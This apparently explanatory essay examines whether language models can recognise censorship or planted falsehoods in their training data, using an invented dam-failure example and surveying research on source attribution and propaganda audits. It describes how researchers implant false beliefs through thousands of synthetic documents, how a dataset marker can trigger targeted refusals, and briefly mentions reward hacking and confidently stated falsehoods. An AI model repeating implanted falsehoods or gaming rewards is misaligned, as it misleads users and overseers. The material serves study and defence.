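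- The children in these stories come to distrust their parents and rebel, so the model may do the same to its developers.

Variengien calls the argument speculative, and recommends honest training data instead.

One commenter replied that there seemed to be no empirical evidence for Variengien's argument, and saw no reason why a model should resent this treatment more than ordinary post-training, which also shapes its behavior. Variengien agreed that the evidence was weak. Existing results don't support the argument. The filtered model from Tice and colleagues chose harmful actions 31% of the time, compared with 45% for the unfiltered model. But the questions did not measure trust, and a model of that size probably could not reason about its own training as Variengien describes.

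Another commenter asked why a model would expect its training data to be a certain way. The commenter argued that developers already use artificial text for many purposes, and that what ends up in a corpus depends on cost, quality and availability "rather than any natural standard". Variengien answered that models will care more about text that changes their picture of the world than about artificial mathematics exercises, for example.

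A model that has read only filtered text may have no standard for what a full corpus would contain, which is a serious objection to the idea that models will notice what is missing. But it could still compare its knowledge of related topics. If it knew a lot about most of virology and strikingly little about one part, it could notice the difference. It may also have read about filtering, because developers publish papers that describe what they removed and why, and these papers can end up in the corpora of later models.

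The argument is more convincing about added text than about removed text. The same commenter pointed out that a model would have to either understand its situation during pretraining, which seems unlikely, or recall the documents in detail afterwards. Variengien suggested a third possibility, that artificial and real documents leave different traces in the model and its later personality draws on those traces. A removed document leaves no trace of its own, so this mechanism could not reveal it. It is also disputed whether models treat text from unreliable sources differently.

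Both commenters favored openness with the model as a simple precaution. Developers could state in the training text that certain documents are artificial and explain their purpose, which Variengien considered easy and worth doing. They could also state what text they removed and why. If developers disclosed that they had filtered out weapons research, the model would have less reason to feel deceived and could warn users that its knowledge of the subject was incomplete.

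Such a statement would work like the "missing line" markers in AbsenceBench, since the model would no longer have to find the gap. It would also make recognition harder to test, because a model that reported the filtering might only be repeating what its developers had said. It would help only with filtering that developers know about and are willing to admit. The government that hid the deaths at Orlec would not have labeled the gap, and the developer of Model A may never have known about it.

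## Whether a model can doubt what it was trained to believe

Even if a model can't find a gap in its own training data, someone could tell it about one. Suppose a historian warns Model A that its account of Orlec comes from a controlled press, and asks it to reconsider. If Model A then doubted the official report, it would reach level 4, though only with the historian's help.

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) ran the closest experiment to this in *Believe It or Not*. They trained language models to believe false claims, told the models they had done so, and checked whether the models gave the claims up. The experiment tests resistance to added text, because they removed nothing from the original corpus. For most of the claims, the models had also read the truth.

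### How researchers implant a belief

An implanted belief is a false claim that researchers train into a model. Slocum and colleagues first wrote several paragraphs describing a world in which the claim is true. For the claim that traders unconsciously set prices at ratios from the Fibonacci sequence, the description included an invented discovery from 2018, an analysis of 14 million trades and a set of brain scans. A language model then turned the description into 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers. The researchers then trained a finished model on these documents and an equal number of ordinary web pages. In most of their tests, they trained Meta's Llama 3.3 70B on one claim at a time.

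They implanted 24 claims at four levels of plausibility. The last column of the table gives the result of their strictest test, which looked inside a smaller model for signs that a claim was false.

| Grade | Example of a false claim | What the model had already read | Did the strictest test expose the claims? |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the model's knowledge cutoff | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 | Nothing that contradicts it | No, none of them |
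| Before the cutoff | The golfer Dustin Johnson refused to join the LIV Golf tour in 2022 | Reports of what really happened | Only two of five |
| Subtle | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Technical knowledge that conflicts with it | Yes |
| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Basic science that conflicts with it | Yes |

When the researchers trained the model on 40,000 paraphrases of a single description instead of varied documents, it repeated the claim just as readily but applied it less often to related problems. A government may therefore implant a deeper belief if its account appears in newspapers, textbooks and forum posts than if it has a single article reprinted.

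### Warnings, arguments and longer reasoning

In the first challenge, a prompt warned the model that its developers had just trained it on something false and instructed it to use common sense and "answer according to what you actually believe, not what you were taught". The warning lowered belief in the implanted claims only slightly. In a second test, the model read a passage based on the false claim and was asked to identify what was wrong with it. It usually missed the falsehood, except when the claim was one of the least plausible.

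The researchers also had another model, Claude 4 Sonnet, argue against the claim for four turns and point out the contradictions it caused. The trained models mostly held their position and often tried to persuade Claude by citing details from the invented documents, though they abandoned some egregious claims.

These tests can expose a shallow belief. When the researchers put a false claim in the model's instructions instead of training the model on it, the model used the claim in ordinary tasks but often abandoned it under pressure. A model told to pretend that a claim was true also did badly once it had to scrutinize its own reasoning, so the trained models were probably not just pretending.

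More time to think made almost no difference. The researchers implanted six claims, two from each grade except the first, in Qwen3-32B, a model that reasons in writing before it answers. They asked it to think in up to 30 steps, or to imagine spending a full working day on the question, and told it to consider whether its knowledge was reliable. No method consistently weakened the beliefs. The model changed its position in at most 10% of its reasoning. When it did, it tended to move toward the truth on egregious claims and away from it on more plausible ones. In one case, after learning that cakes bake best at 450°F, it noted that 350°F was the common advice but still chose 450°F.

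Slocum and colleagues suspect that developers don't train models to question what they firmly believe. Developers could start doing so. The longest reasoning the researchers tested was also only about 1,200 tokens, very short for a current model. But size alone did not weaken the false beliefs, which larger open models held at least as strongly as smaller ones across a range of 1 to 72 billion parameters. In OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family, the largest model held them most strongly.

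As a test of level 4, the warning should also go to models trained on true claims, which ought to keep them.

### Looking for the false belief inside the model

A model might defend a claim while representing it internally as false. To check for this, the researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, on 200 true and false statements about general knowledge. They then applied it to the implanted claims. Except for claims in the egregious grade, the probe mostly classified the implanted claims as true and the facts they had replaced as false.

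In the strictest test, which gave the probe a better chance, Slocum and colleagues trained 20 false and 20 true claims into one small model and added 20 facts they had not trained in. They searched for any single direction in the model's activity that separated false from true, and tested each probe on a claim it had not seen. The probes identified the subtle and egregious falsehoods, but missed every claim about events after the cutoff and three of the five about earlier events.

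Even a successful probe doesn't prove that the model disbelieves a claim. The invented documents used words such as "surprising" far more often than ordinary web text, and the probe may have partly relied on that difference. The cases where the probe failed are more informative about censorship. If no simple signal separates a plausible implanted falsehood from a fact, the model has no such signal to use either, though it could still have a more complicated one.

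### Why plausible falsehoods survive

The inverse cube law conflicts with much of the other physics the model had learned. After training on this claim, the model used it to solve problems, but correctly identified it as false when asked to criticize a passage that stated it. The model had retained its earlier knowledge, and the second task brought it out. Where a golfer chose to play in 2022 affects hardly anything else, so a model reasoning carefully from its other knowledge would find little to contradict a false claim about it.

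The researchers could partly predict which false claims would take hold from the probability the original model assigned to each one relative to the true claim. On most tests, this relative probability explained nearly 60% of the variation in how well the claims took hold. Less plausible claims also needed more distinct documents. When the researchers cut the number of different documents from 40,000 to 2,000 without shortening the training, belief in the plausible claims stayed as strong, but belief in one egregious claim fell from 80% to 50%.

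This is bad news for detecting false political history. Many official accounts are plausible because they describe ordinary events, such as a reservoir being repaired or a crowd going home. Model A's case is closest to the first grade of claim, because censors had removed the reports that would have contradicted the falsehood. The results for this grade are a little less impressive than they look, because the researchers chose false claims that the original model already treated as believable. But a competent censor would also choose a believable account.

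Training on the false documents had a side effect that resembles the loss of level 2 recognition. The original model declined to answer questions about events after its cutoff half the time because it lacked the information. After the training, it declined only 20% of the time. Official text can apparently lead a model to give confident wrong answers where it had rightly declined to answer before.

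Large lies should be harder to protect than small ones because more records can contradict them. A government that denies a famine has to deal with census figures, grain prices, family memoirs and the later careers of officials, and any of these left in the training data could contradict the denial. A model could therefore have reason to doubt the official history of a famine even if it has no reason to doubt the official account of the repairs at Orlec.

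### What a model says and what it uses

An implanted belief can also affect some kinds of answers much more than others. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained eight models on short statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin", using 1,000 statements for each country they altered. On direct questions, the models preferred the false capital at least 95.8% of the time. In another test, a fixed program used a model's answers to yes-or-no questions to choose the capital from eight cards. It picked the false capital in only 2.7% to 21.3% of games. A wrong capital is a very implausible claim and the training statements were repetitive, so this result fits Slocum and colleagues' findings on plausibility and variety.

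Tian and Rizoiu also used real Facebook posts that falsely claimed police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 arsonists over Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. Police had taken legal action against 183 people, but had charged only 24 of them with deliberately lighting fires. A Qwen model trained on the posts produced claims of arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers about the fires, compared with 3 of 36 after training on corrected posts and 1 of 36 after training on neutral text. Thirteen of those 15 answers were to prompts that didn't mention arson.

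The models often failed to reproduce the number 183 but still repeated the story. The misleading wording about arrests produced the same assertion even when the training text contained the correct figure of 24. A partial correction to Model A could fail in the same way. If its developer added the true death toll at Orlec, the model might learn the number and still repeat the government's explanation for the dam's failure.

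Some researchers doubt that "belief" is the right word here. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) warns that a model trained on invented documents may be playing a role, or may accept a claim in one context and reject it in another. It also warns that checking an implanted belief is no easier than checking an ordinary one. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) adapted the tests by Slocum and colleagues to beliefs about reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how a task is scored. Implanting these beliefs did not keep the model from becoming broadly misaligned when it later learned to cheat. For the question of censorship, it is probably enough that a model keeps giving the false account when challenged.

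### Asking the model what was planted

Slocum and colleagues also asked models to name the false claim recently trained into them. This is closer to the historian's question, because the model has to find the suspicious belief by itself. In an early version of the training that used only the false documents, some models mentioned the right subject. One that had learned a false story about the approval of the drug Relyvrio suggested that its knowledge of that drug might be wrong.

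The model mentioned the planted subject about as often when the researchers asked for a *true* claim it had recently learned as when they asked for a false one. Training on thousands of documents about the subject had made the model likely to bring it up in answer to either question, so mentioning it wasn't evidence that the model recognized the claims as false. Mixing ordinary web pages into the training data reduced this effect. The researchers nearly eliminated it by also starting each false document with a special tag, so that the model learned to bring up the subject mainly after seeing the tag.

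Asking whether the model held any *surprising* beliefs worked better, but only because the invented documents repeatedly described their claims as surprising. State newspapers seldom describe the official account that way. Their articles are also a small part of a corpus that covers thousands of subjects, so no single story would stand out as the planted ones did.

### Training on documents labeled false

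In another experiment, the researchers began every invented document with a warning that someone had inserted it to make language models believe something false. A longer version listed which parts were untrue. The warnings weakened belief in egregious claims but had little or no effect on other claims. Attributing the documents to a place called "Makebelievistan" didn't help either.

The models could understand these warnings. When asked whether such a document was trustworthy, they easily identified the disclaimer and answered no. Even without a disclaimer, the original Llama model rated most of the invented documents as highly artificial, but it still learned from them. During training, a model only has to predict the next token, and the text after a disclaimer is as useful for that as any other text.

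General knowledge of the technique didn't protect the model. The researchers trained it on 40,000 paraphrases of an Anthropic blog post that explained how to implant beliefs with invented documents, and then used the same technique to implant a false belief. The technique worked as well as before. This is the best evidence so far that level 1 knowledge does not lead to level 4.

One kind of label did work. The researchers put the false claims in conversations with instructions telling the model to pretend they were true. Later, without those instructions, the model no longer believed the claims. The researchers suggest that the training changed how the model plays a role but not its ordinary answers. The same instruction was less effective at the top of a document. So developers who know that a text is false can keep a model from believing it, but they have to present it as fiction that the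 model is performing, and a state newspaper enters the training data with no such instruction.

### Do models learn which sources to trust?

People discount a newspaper that has often misled them. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, tested whether a model can learn during training to discount unreliable sources. They replaced the names of famous people with random codes, so that "xyz" might stand for Cleopatra. They then gave the model short definitions of whom each code stood for, and started each definition with one of two random tags to represent its source.

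In the first stage of training, definitions with one tag always agreed with a separate set of questions and answers about the same codes, while definitions with the other tag never did. The second stage introduced new codes, some defined with the first tag and some with the second, but no questions. Afterward, the model answered questions about the new codes more accurately if their definitions had carried the reliable tag. Since the tags were meaningless strings, the model must have learned from the first stage which one was reliable.

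The effect was small but statistically significant over 20 runs. It first became noticeable in a model with 1 billion parameters, grew with model size, and weakened when the tags were less consistent. When asked directly whose name a code stood for, models did even better on definitions with a completely new tag than on those with the reliable tag. The researchers could not explain why.

Slocum and colleagues looked for a similar effect by editing their invented documents. They attributed the claims to famous people and institutions, to invented ones, or to nobody, which made no real difference. Replacing technical language with everyday language lowered belief on some tests, but this also made the documents more generic.

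| | Krasheninnikov and colleagues | Slocum and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Main model | Pythia, 2.8 billion parameters | Llama 3.3, 70 billion parameters |
| Sign of the source | A random tag before each definition | Names of people and institutions |
| Evidence of the source's reliability | About 1,000 definitions per tag, always right or always wrong | Whatever the model had learned before the experiment |
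| Text for each new claim | One short definition | 40,000 documents |
| Effect of a more reliable source | Small but significant | Little or none |

The two results are compatible. A source's track record may matter when a model has read a claim once, and matter much less when 40,000 documents repeat it. The tags were also an unusually clear signal. No real newspaper is always right or always wrong, and copied web pages often omit the newspaper's name.

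In the first experiment, a "reliable" source was one that agreed with the rest of the training data, since the model had no other way to judge. When censors remove contradictory reports and many websites copy the official wording, the state newspaper agrees with nearly everything else in the corpus, so a model that learned trust in this way could come to trust the censored press *more*. Foreign reports in the corpus might prevent that, but nobody seems to have tested it.

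Models have an easier task when the prompt names the sources. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) gave models conflicting claims and found that they clearly preferred those from more credible sources. But even then their judgment can be poor. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) told two models that a predictor was right 0% of the time and then showed them its answer to a multiple-choice question. The models should have ruled that answer out, but on average they moved toward it.

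### Does a model have special access to what it learned?

A person who doubts a belief can sometimes remember where it came from, such as a tabloid. To do something similar, a model would need privileged access, meaning information about itself that an outsider couldn't get from the same text. Research on privileged access has mostly studied models' behavior or their momentary internal states, and the evidence is mixed.

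*Looking Inward* (2024) defines introspection as access to facts about oneself that do not follow from the training data alone. In its experiments, models trained to predict their own answers to hypothetical questions did so better than other models trained on the same records of those answers. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, object that a model would predict itself better simply because it is more similar to itself than to any other model.

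They therefore compared 21 open models, including some that differed only in their random starting point. For pairs of sentences, such as a grammatical one and a nearly identical ungrammatical one, they recorded which sentence a model rated as more probable and also asked the model directly which was better. If a model can inspect its own knowledge, its answers should match its own probabilities better than they match those of a very similar model. The answers did not match better, and a second experiment on predicting words gave the same result. The models answered most of the grammar questions correctly, so they had understood the task.

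*Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) reports the strongest result in favor. Models were asked to predict, for example, a particular word in their own next answer, or how they would resolve an ethical dilemma after reasoning about it. On average, they predicted themselves better than other models predicted them (p = 0.021). But most of the other models were quite different from the ones they were predicting, so the objection by Song and colleagues seems to apply too.

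*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) reached a less favorable conclusion, finding that models' descriptions of their own behavior predicted other models' behavior nearly as well as their own. This is probably because models learn a general picture of AI assistants from text about them. Training a model on records of its own behavior is an imperfect remedy, because the training changes the behavior and makes the records out of date.

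#### Noticing that something is wrong

Lindsey's experiments, in which a model reports a concept that researchers have inserted into its internal activity, avoid some of these problems because the prompt gives no clue to the concept. Later studies have narrowed the conclusions drawn from these experiments. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated them on large open models, which detected that something unusual had happened but often couldn't identify the concept. The models tended to guess common, concrete words such as "apple".

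In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) added a condition that pushed four open models toward a concept through the prompt, without directly altering their internal activity. The models often still reported that a concept had been inserted. They may have been detecting something odd without distinguishing whether it came from the prompt or from a change to their internal activity.

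A model can also do well on such a test because the answer is easy to find. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) disturbed a model's processing of one sentence out of nine and asked which one it was. In the best setting, the model answered correctly 89.6% of the time, compared with 11.1% for guessing. A simple probe reached 99.1%, and it did better than chance even on an untrained network. The model reported something real about its internal activity, but it was so easy to detect that success here need not extend to information that is harder to detect.

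A sense that something is odd would be little help to Model A, because its belief about Orlec would not register as a disturbance. The belief came from ordinary training on ordinary-looking text, and nobody is interfering with the model when it answers.

One of the tests that Singh and colleagues examined came from an earlier study of beliefs. That study put false evidence in a prompt, for instance that the capital of France is Rome, and asked models to judge how strongly they held the competing beliefs. Doing this well would suggest that a model can weigh what it learned in training against what it has just read. But a classifier that saw only two names, such as "France" and "Rome", did as well or better. In the comparison with Google's Gemma model, the classifier was right 57% of the time on one measure and the model 48%. The test also measured only the strength of a belief, not whether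 a model could identify the belief's source.

#### When a belief was learned

The nearest thing to a test of whether a model can tell where a fact came from is a test of whether it can tell when it learned the fact. In *Fresh in memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) trained a small Llama model on six sets of facts that differed only in the order of training. A probe could then distinguish facts about people in the first set from facts about people in the last with about 90% accuracy, although the probe had not seen those people before. After some extra training, the model itself could report, with about 80% accuracy, the stage in which it had learned about someone.

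The trace was surprisingly durable. When the researchers trained the model on all six sets mixed together for another 30 rounds, the probe's accuracy fell to about 63%, still above the 50% expected from guessing. So a model can retain information about when it learned a fact, and can learn to report it. This is an exception to the discouraging results on introspection, but it doesn't show that a model can tell who wrote the text or whether a censor selected it.

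The probe also depended on the difference in timing. When the researchers mixed the six sets from the beginning in a control experiment, the probe did no better than guessing. This kind of signal might help with Model B, which was trained on the survivors' memoirs before it was post-trained on the official version. It would not help with Model A if the developer had mixed the official report on Orlec into the rest of the corpus.

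## Methods for flagging beliefs with slanted sources

Model A cannot tell that its account of Orlec came from a government, partly because its developer mixed the official report into the corpus without its source. If the developer had kept every document's web address, it could have trained the model on the addresses too. Other people can examine the finished model, for instance by searching its corpus or by asking it the same question in another language. These methods could all help detect provenance bias, a slant in a belief that comes from how someone selected or controlled its sources.

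Researchers developed most of these methods for other purposes, such as speeding up training or checking citations, and nobody seems to have tested them on a corpus with known censorship.

| Method | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Source-aware training | Documents with identifiers, before training | An answer that cites a training document |
| Source labels | Documents that start with a web address or country | Answers that change with the label |
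| Corpus tracing | An answer and the full training corpus | Training documents that resemble the answer |
| Cross-language check | One question in several languages | Contradictions between the answers |
| Reference model | Two models trained on different corpora | Subjects on which they differ |
| Self-judgment | The model's own answer | A verdict or a confidence score |
| Web search | A claim | Outside sources for or against it |

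### Training a model to cite its sources

Source-aware training teaches a model to name the training document behind an answer. Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues tried it on a model with 1.1 billion parameters (*Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, 2024). They generated 100,000 short documents about invented people and gave each document an identifier made from pieces of the people's surnames. They trained the model first on the documents, with the identifier after every sentence, and then on sample questions with answers and citations for half of the documents. They used questions about the other half to test whether the model could cite documents it had never practiced citing.

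The model answered 88.8% of those questions correctly. When it did, it also picked the right document 47.3% of the time, or 39.8% when the identifiers were random numbers. Placing the identifier only once, at the beginning or end of a document, hardly worked unless the model first recited the rest of the document. Repeating it after every sentence made the training text about 80% longer.

Real documents are much harder for a model to cite. In *Cite Pretrain*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025) used Wikipedia articles, web pages, scientific papers and newly written documents, and had models cite them by title. When they only added the title to each passage, 2.4% of a 7-billion-parameter model's citations for the scientific papers and new documents were correct. They then had other models write questions and answers about the documents, some asking what a given document said and others asking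 for the source of a fact. Training on this material raised the share of correct citations to between 24% and 33%, depending on the type of document, but the added text was seven times the size of the original corpus.

A model can also memorize a document's title without being able to cite it as the source of an answer. After extra repetition, one version named the right title 74.6% of the time when given a whole document, but only 6.0% of the time when it had to find the source of its own answer. OpenAI's GPT-4.1, without this training, scored 93% on the scientific questions but cited none of the right papers. The comparison is a little unfair to GPT-4.1 because the researchers could restrict only their own models to a list of real titles.

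If Model A could cite the official report, a reader would at least learn that the story came from a government. But the report has many reprints, and the model might cite a copy on a machine manufacturer's website instead. Khalifa and colleagues didn't test this case, because each fact in their experiment appeared in only one document. Huang and colleagues merged near-identical documents under one title. The same step would help here if the developer kept the earliest publisher's name, because all the reprints would then count as one source.

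Khalifa and colleagues suggest saving money by applying the method only to sources known to be reliable, such as Wikipedia. That would defeat the purpose here, because readers most need to see the unreliable sources.

A model can name the collection an answer came from more easily than the specific document. In *DebugLM*, Mo, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained two 8-billion-parameter models on five datasets and taught them to add the dataset's name to an answer whenever the prompt began with a secret marker. The models named the right dataset about 96% of the time. However, the datasets covered subjects as different as invented authors and medical advice, and a small separate classifier did slightly better by recognizing which dataset an answer resembled. The official report on Orlec and a survivor's memoir would be harder to tell apart because they cover the same subject.

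The same training let developers name a dataset and have the model refuse questions related to it, which it did nearly every time. A developer could use this to make the model refuse questions related to articles from state newspapers, and a government could do the same with articles from the foreign press.

### Source labels in pretraining

A simpler approach puts a label at the start of each document and lets the model learn what kind of text follows. Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *CTRL*, trained a model this way on labels such as "Wikipedia", the names of Reddit forums, and web addresses. They could then run the model in reverse to ask which label best fitted a sentence:

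p(source | text) ∝ p(text | source) × p(source)

The researchers gave every source the same starting probability because otherwise the largest ones dominated. Suppose a model had only two labels, one for a state newspaper and one for a foreign newspaper, and the official sentence about Orlec was 20 times as probable after the state newspaper's label as after the foreign one's. The formula would then give the state newspaper a probability of 20/21, or about 95%.

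That figure measures how closely a text resembles a source, which is weaker than showing that the text came from it. When Keskar and colleagues tested "Global warming is a lie." with a full stop, the best match was a forum for unpopular opinions, but without the full stop it was a forum for simple explanations. They warn that the ranking does not measure truth, and that the model often attributed contradictory statements to the same source.

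Later work has mostly valued labels for making training more efficient. *Beyond URLs* (2025) found that a model trained on 60 billion tokens with detailed labels performed as well as one trained on 100 billion without them. But a model that always sees labels in training does worse when they are missing, so *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) drops them for the last 10% of training. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found that labels can weaken a model's ability to infer the hidden properties of a text from a short passage. A model trained with labels might therefore be worse at recognizing state text that has lost its label.

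The best evidence that labels affect factual answers comes from *MAPLE* (Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos, 2026), which trained matched models on the same English-language news, with and without each article's web address, country and continent. It then tested them on questions whose answers depend on the country, such as which agency releases census numbers. Both kinds of model saw the country in the prompt, and the test counted how often a model shifted toward the right answer for each of two countries. Training with labels raised this rate from 6.0% to 7.8% in models with 1 billion parameters, and from 21.4% to 24.1% in models with 3 billion.

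These gains are modest, and even the better model usually failed to switch. Nearly all of the improvement came from the web address, and adding the country or continent changed little. Relying on the address is a problem for tracing propaganda, because most copies of Chinese state text in the web corpus that Waight and colleagues searched were not on government or news sites.

Mukherjee and colleagues also left continents out of some training runs. These models were worse at predicting text from the missing continent, with or without labels. Similarly, labels could help Model B separate the memoirs from the official report, but they can't supply the memoirs Model A never had.

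### Tracing an answer to an open corpus

After training, anyone with access to a model's full corpus can search it for the source of an answer. The Allen Institute for AI publishes the training text of its OLMo models, and *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that searches all 4.6 trillion tokens in about 4.5 seconds. The tool finds passages of an answer that appear word for word in the corpus, keeps the longest and most unusual ones, and shows up to ten documents for each, usually with a link to the original web page.

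The tool is fast because it looks only for exact wording, but this is also its main weakness. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports that renaming the variables in computer code made OLMoTrace ineffective at finding the source of passages longer than 15 tokens. Translation also changes the wording, so the tool could not connect an English answer about Orlec to a report in the local language.

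Liu and colleagues warn that a matching document may not have caused the answer and may not support it. A memoir that quoted the official report to deny it would match just as well as the report itself. *DataDignity* (2026) offers a way to measure this problem, using 3,537 invented articles along with decoys that resemble the right article but don't support the answer.

Influence functions are meant to get closer to the cause of a prediction by estimating how it would change if one document were missing from the model's training data. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested the method in *Under the Influence* by training small models with and without the text that contained a particular fact or type of grammar. The documents the method ranked highest were relevant on average, but they did not always contain the fact in question. The paper also cites a study of larger models in which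 documents supporting a fact were among the 500 most influential in only 30% to 55% of cases.

Tracing can also start from a list of suspect websites. DFRLab, a group that investigates disinformation, reported in April 2026 that it had found material from the Pravda network, a large set of Kremlin-linked websites, in Common Crawl. Such a search shows what developers could have collected, but they may have filtered it out before training.

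All these searches start from text that exists, so they can't retrieve a deleted report. But if Model A recalls no local reporting on Orlec, a search for the town's name would show whether the corpus contains none or the model didn't retain it. Similar searches would show how many articles the corpus contains about comparable towns. Few people can do this for the leading commercial models, because the companies keep their training data secret.

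### Asking the same question in several languages

A cross-language check needs no access to the training corpus. An auditor asks the model the same question in several languages, translates the answers into one language, and looks for claims that contradict each other. The Nature audits by Waight and colleagues compared only how favorable the answers were, so it is unknown how often such a contradiction leads to a censored fact.

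Many contradictions will have ordinary causes. *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (Greene and Shapiro, 2026) mentions a separate audit of questions about voting in the 2026 US election, in which every major commercial model did much worse in Spanish than in English. Censorship is a very unlikely reason for that gap. Mukherjee and colleagues asked all their questions in English because tests that change the language along with the country can't easily separate knowledge of the country from translation quality.

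A model trained on text labeled by source would allow a cleaner check. The questioner could ask the same question twice in the same language, first with a state newspaper's label before it and then with a foreign newspaper's label. Translation could not explain a difference between the two answers. Ordinary editorial differences still could, so the questioner would also need to test subjects that no censor cares about.

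Agreement between languages is weak evidence that a claim is sound. If the only foreign accounts of Orlec were translations of the official report, Model A would give the same false answer in every language.

### Comparison with a reference model

Researchers can compare two models instead of one model's answers in two languages. They train one on the suspect corpus and the other on a reference corpus, then list the subjects on which the models disagree. Yang and Roberts did this with word embeddings. For language models, researchers can usefully measure surprisal, which is higher when a model assigns a text lower probability. If a foreign report about Orlec had much higher surprisal under Model A than under the reference model, Model A's training data probably contained less about what the report describes.

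In *MAPLE*, Mukherjee and colleagues trained separate models on news from Africa, America, Asia and Europe, and each model predicted news from its own continent better than news from the others. A comparison between a Chinese and a foreign corpus would likewise flag many harmless differences, such as coverage of local sports clubs and train timetables.

Researchers could reduce this by comparing related subjects, such as by checking whether the gap between the models is larger for dam failures than for floods in the same towns. They would still need a reference corpus that covers those towns well, and nobody has one for most local history. Where such text exists, they could run a version that takes little compute, since each 1-billion-parameter model in *MAPLE* took about five days to train on four processors.

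### Asking the model to judge its own answer

The easiest check is to ask the model whether its answer is right. Qwen3 could identify most of its own false answers about censored subjects, but it had learned the truth in pretraining. Confidence scores are much less reliable. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (Mason and Anand, 2026) found that models from four families reported the highest confidence when they were inventing plausible falsehoods.

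The ratings were scored by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random ratings would score 0.5, and the models scored between 0.28 and 0.36. A user choosing between two answers would have done better by trusting the one with the lower confidence rating.

Token entropy, a measure taken from inside the model, worked better. It is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible next words and low when one word dominates. It separated correct answers from invented ones with an AUC of 0.757. But the pattern reversed for invented citations, so entropy would be a poor check on whether a model had named its sources correctly.

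Neither measure would help with Model A. It learned about the repairs from many copies of the same report, so it would probably have low entropy and high confidence, just as it would for a true fact that many websites repeat.

### Web search and data voids

A web search can find information that the corpus lacks. If a survivor's memoir appeared online after Model A's training, the model could find it and correct its belief. This makes search the most direct route to level 4, but it works only if someone independent has written about the subject.

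A data void is a subject on which a search finds little or no reliable material. The term comes from research on search engines by Golebiewski and boyd (2019). When only interested parties cover a subject, their pages fill the results, and a chatbot that searches the web will tend to use them. For example, if a government claims to have captured a village and journalists ignore the claim because nothing happened there, a search for the village returns mostly the government's reports.

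*Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) cites earlier research suggesting that hostile states may target data voids to influence chatbots. Censorship can also create a void by removing independent accounts. A search about Orlec from inside the country might return only the official report and its reprints, which would appear to confirm what the model already believed.

#### Two audits with very different results

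Two audits from late 2026 seem to disagree about how often search leads chatbots to repeat propaganda. *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), a brief from the Global Disinformation Index, reports that two models repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in about 70% of their answers. Greene and Shapiro found much lower rates in *Systematic Evaluation of Nation-State Propaganda in LLM Outputs* (2026).

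| | GDI | Greene and Shapiro |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | Only subjects that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream outlets hardly cover | 6,000 questions, generated from Kremlin propaganda and from news about Ukraine |
| Models | Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large | Five leading models |
| Answers | 128 from each model on contested or false claims | Nearly 90,000 |
| Main measure | The answer repeats the claim, even with a warning | The answer aligns with a Kremlin narrative |
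| Result | 70% for Claude, 71% for Mistral | Less than 10%, and lower still for ordinary questions |

Part of the gap exists because GDI counted an answer as repeating a claim even when it did so to question the claim. Among the answers that repeated the claim, Claude flagged or contradicted it in 60% and Mistral in 20%. Claude presented the claim as true in 28% of these answers (about 20% of all 128), and Mistral did so in 48% (about 34% of all 128).

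Those rates are still well above 10%, and the choice of questions probably explains most of the remaining gap. GDI deliberately looked for subjects with no reliable coverage. Greene and Shapiro also asked about Kremlin narratives, but many of those concern the main events of the war, which thousands of journalists cover. Greene and Shapiro attribute the higher rates in earlier studies mainly to those studies' small scale, but that can't be the whole reason, because a small sample makes an estimate less certain without pushing it upward. Their other criticism, that some studies didn't make clear how they chose their questions, is more convincing.

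An earlier audit, *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, supports this explanation. It examined 416 answers that four chatbots gave in April 2025. Only 5% supported a false claim, and 8% cited the Pravda network. Nearly all the Pravda citations came in response to very specific questions that matched stories on Pravda sites that mainstream outlets hadn't covered. The type of product also matters. In NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), chatbots did well on 30 questions based on false narratives, but some summaries at the top of search results warranted more caution.

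The two audits therefore measure different risks. Greene and Shapiro's figure is the better guide to what someone reading about the war in Ukraine will encounter. GDI's figure is more relevant to a question about Orlec, a small town that only the government has written about, though that figure comes from two models and a narrow set of subjects.

GDI also tested a list of 191 websites to exclude from Claude's search. Those sites appeared in the results for 30 of 34 matched answers without the list and for one with it, but Claude agreed with the false claim about as often either way. The numbers are too small to rule out an effect, but blocking a known source doesn't supply missing reliable information, and other sites may carry the same story.

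### One claim, several checks

Each method covers a different weakness, so a careful reader would combine them. Suppose researchers have Model A's corpus and want to check its claim that the authorities drained the Orlec reservoir for repairs in August 1987. The results below are invented to show how evidence would accumulate.

| Check | Result | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the model if the claim is accurate | It says yes, with high confidence | Almost nothing |
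| Trace the wording in the corpus | 140 pages share the same sentences, and the oldest is from the state news agency | There is one source, not 140 |
| Search the corpus for other reports on Orlec | There are none from 1987 | The reports are missing, and the model did not just forget them |
| Search for similar events | Local newspapers described repairs at 11 of 12 comparable dams in detail | The silence is unusual |
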